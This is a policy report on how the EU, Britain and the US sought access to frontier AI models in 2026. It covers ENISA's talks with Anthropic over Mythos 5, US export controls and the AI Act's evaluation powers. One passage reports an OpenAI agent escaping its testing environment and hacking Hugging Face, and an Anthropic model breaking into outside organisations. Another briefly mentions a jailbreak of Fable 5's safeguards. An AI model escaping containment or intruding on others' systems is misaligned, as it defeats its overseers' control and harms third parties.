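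Before they had settled the terms, an American export control order on 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, but ENISA's access took about ten more weeks. The published accounts do not explain the delay. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

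Reports conflict on whether ENISA had any access before September. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in July that it did. But an ENISA official had said in early June that the agency had no active access, and the Commission presented the September access as new. Bertuzzi may have mistaken the offer of access for access itself.

Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests that ENISA got the model by agreement. BDM instead names Article 55 of the AI Act as the legal basis, but that article sets out what developers must do about serious risks. The power to demand access is in Article 92. That power may still have helped the Commission before it took effect, because Anthropic made its offer two months earlier, when it could expect that the Commission would soon be able to demand access.

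The accounts also do not describe what ENISA can do with the model. Under the Commission's plans for a shared European testing platform, participants would use "their own model access keys", so ENISA most likely sends questions to Anthropic's servers. Nothing published suggests that ENISA can examine the model's internals or use a version without safeguards.

### Why OpenAI and Britain had an easier time

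While Anthropic was still refusing, OpenAI offered the EU access to its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The offer covered European businesses, governments and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It also included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". ENISA later received GPT-6 Astra too, before it got Mythos 5.

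OpenAI had a commercial reason to be generous, since it could win goodwill in Brussels while its main competitor was turning the Commission down. The Commission accepted OpenAI's model and kept asking for Anthropic's, so OpenAI did not obviously take sales from Anthropic the way the complying vendor takes them from the refusing one in the earlier illustration. But Regnier publicly contrasted the two companies, which must have put some pressure on Anthropic.

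Britain had access to Mythos months before the EU. Its AI Security Institute tested the model while the Commission was still asking for access, and then spent part of the spring testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

According to Bertuzzi, OpenAI and Anthropic prefer to have the British institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. RUSI likewise notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British institute can tell a developer about faults it finds and publish its findings, but it cannot impose a fine. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, gave Schaefer a different reason. He said that the British institute had a proven record while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", and that Anthropic may have wanted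 only the best testers and a low risk of leaks.

Both explanations are plausible, and the British case does not help decide between them because the institute has experience but no power over developers. ENISA also lacks that power and still waited five months, which is some evidence for Law's view. But Anthropic may have seen ENISA and the AI Office as parts of the same government.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

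The Commission has had a stronger position since 2 August. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the law, if the developer's documents do not settle the matter, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

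Under a second regulation, in force since 10 August, the Commission must specify the technical means and the deadline for access. It may also set a minimum speed, so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for testing. The text, published on EUR-Lex, lists what the Commission may request: APIs, internal access, source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The access it requests must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

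A developer that refuses access risks a large penalty. For the most powerful models, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The powers have limits, though. Bertuzzi reports that technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before a model reaches the market. This dispute matters most for a model like Mythos, which a developer may release to a few partners long before it is released more widely, if it ever is. The Commission also lacks testers. According to its action plan, most of the leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU, and the Commission does not expect to support a European one until 2027.

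The action plan promises a "blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how developers of models with advanced hacking skills can give European organisations access to them. It will suggest criteria for who gets a model and how to keep it secure, and include measures for when a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The blueprint will not bind developers, and The Record notes that the whole plan has no legal force. The EU therefore still relies on agreement for early access to the newest models.

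The AI Office first used its new powers to request information. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that it had sent requests to developers of the most advanced models around the world. She did not name the developers, but Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations.

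Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Its requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the law exempts research and therefore does not cover the testing in which the incidents occurred. If the answers do not satisfy the AI Office, Article 92 lets it evaluate the models and demand access to them. That would test its powers much better than the negotiations over Mythos did.

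### The home government steps in

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a process for American agencies to examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The government originally wanted 90 days, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). Participation is voluntary, but the tests that measure a model's hacking skills are classified. The EU publishes the grounds on which it may request access, as RUSI points out, whereas nobody outside the American process can see its criteria.

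Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had launched three days earlier. ChinaTalk describes the order as a private "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone who used its models through shared cloud services, so it switched both off worldwide.

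The reason was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details. It also said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified.

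The order made no exception for allies. British officials asked the White House for one and were told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain's institute had been given early access, but this did not exempt the country. The Commission complained that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). After spending two months persuading Anthropic to share the model, it also had to persuade the American government, and opened its own talks with the White House.

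The US government began restoring access on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to an approved group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later it lifted the export controls entirely, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

At the government's request, and without waiting for a letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a few partners and told the government who they were. Officials approved a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic made the voluntary process compulsory in practice, although the president's own order had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or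 permitting requirement". The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's behaviour supports its argument.

In early August the administration finished the framework for these reviews and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it covers only closed models and requires high-security storage and detailed records of who uses a model during the review. It also gives "trusted partners" early access, but it is unclear whether a foreign government can be one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

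ENISA started testing Mythos 5 a month after officials completed the framework, so in practice the framework does not seem to stop all sharing with foreign governments. But selected partners had already had access to Mythos 5 since June. Access before release is more valuable to a foreign government, which can then still ask for changes or prepare its defences. It is least clear whether the framework allows sharing at that stage.

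### China, Russia and India

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Officials can also require developers to explain their training data and how the algorithm works. Of all the AI rules, these are the closest to Russian software certification, because the state must approve a service before it is sold and sets its own criteria. They are weak evidence about bargaining with foreign frontier developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China.

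China may also restrict what its own developers can share. In 2020 it added several AI technologies to its list of those that need an export licence, and in October 2026 it proposed new controls on AI exports. Depending on the final rules, a Chinese developer might need permission to install a model on a foreign government's computers. The American order of June stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even on Anthropic's own servers.

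Russia and India made many of the demands for source code, but neither took part in the negotiations over Mythos. Their absence is very weak evidence that they have not approached AI developers, because a private request to an AI company could stay hidden for a long time. Symantec's refusal of Russian reviews took more than a year to become public.

### How well the software comparison holds

Demands for access to AI models have closely resembled earlier demands for source code in some ways. Anthropic and OpenAI sorted governments by how much they trusted them, as Micro Focus did when it restricted reviews by "high-risk" states. The EU did not regard OpenAI's model as a replacement for Mythos, just as India could not replace Ericsson with a more cooperative Chinese supplier in 2010. Both AI developers also preferred an arrangement they could control to one that a regulator imposed, as Microsoft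 did with its source-code programme.

The bargaining positions are very different, though.

| | Source-code reviews | Access to frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Usually several, from different countries | A handful of leading developers, mostly American |
| What the host government wanted | Assurance about a product it could already buy | The product itself, as well as a chance to test it |
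| What it could threaten | To keep the vendor out of its market | Nothing formal at first; since August, fines and recalls in the EU |
| What the home government did | Warned vendors and later required some of them to disclose reviews | Cut off all foreign users within a day |

The second row explains much of the EU's weakness in the spring. A threat to exclude a product works only if the government would rather go without it than accept it on the vendor's terms. Suppose a model is worth 100 to a government that has inspected it and 80 to one that has not, because it might contain a hidden danger. If the next best model is worth 60, the government is better off taking the first one uninspected, and the developer can ignore the threat. If it is worth 90, the government will switch unless it can inspect the first one, so the developer has a reason to allow the inspection.

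The Indian government kept its rules on surveillance cameras, for which buyers had good alternatives. The EU could not threaten to bar Anthropic's model from its market, because it was complaining that Anthropic would not let it have the model. The AI Act gives the EU leverage that Russia and India never had over software vendors that were willing to leave, because the Commission can fine a developer for refusing an evaluation while Europeans go on using its models. A developer could respond by keeping its newest models out of Europe, but it would lose a great deal of business.

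Open-weight models are the main way a government can improve its next best option. RUSI reports that they are catching up with the leading models in hacking tests, though closed models were still better at the hardest parts of an attack. The June order made open-weight models more attractive, because no foreign government can switch off a model that runs on a country's own computers. War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable interruption of American access pushes customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Singapore already uses Alibaba's Qwen in its national AI programme.

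Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, expects similar lasting damage to trust in American technology. He counts about 135 government-funded projects to build national AI in 46 countries. Many were under way before the order, which suggests that countries already wanted independence. The order probably strengthened that wish.

Alternatives matter less when the host government wants the most capable model. The Commission kept pursuing Mythos for months although it could download open-weight models at any time and had already accepted one from OpenAI. A ministry that needs a chatbot for its staff has many more choices and is closer to an ordinary software buyer.

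The biggest difference from the software cases is the home government's power. When the United States objected to Russian source-code reviews, vendors could still allow them, and ArcSight's Russian customers kept working copies of the program regardless. Anthropic's foreign customers had no copy of Mythos or Fable. A host government that negotiates only with the developer may therefore get a promise the developer cannot keep.

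### Testing a model and holding its weights

In these cases, foreign governments are known to have received access only to use or test a model. Published accounts of the talks over Mythos mention no request for a copy of the weights, and no foreign state is known to have demanded one in the 2026 cases. Such demands may have gone unreported, because developers and governments both have reasons to keep them secret.

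The EU regulation of August 2026, however, lists model weights among what the Commission may request, and it leaves the technical means of access to each decision. "Access to model weights" could mean a supervised inspection on the developer's own computers, which would leave the developer in control of the weights, or a copy for the Commission's experts. Because access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, developers have grounds to argue for inspection, at least when the experts could answer the same question that way.

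The American framework may bring a government closer to holding model weights than anything the EU has done so far. It requires secure storage for models under review, but the published descriptions do not specify whether the developer or the government owns the computers that store them.

An American developer that wanted to give its model weights to a foreign government would probably need the US government's permission. The Biden administration proposed export controls on weights in January 2025, as Just Security notes. The current administration has stopped British hospitals from sending questions to Fable 5, so it is unlikely to let a foreign government have the model's weights.
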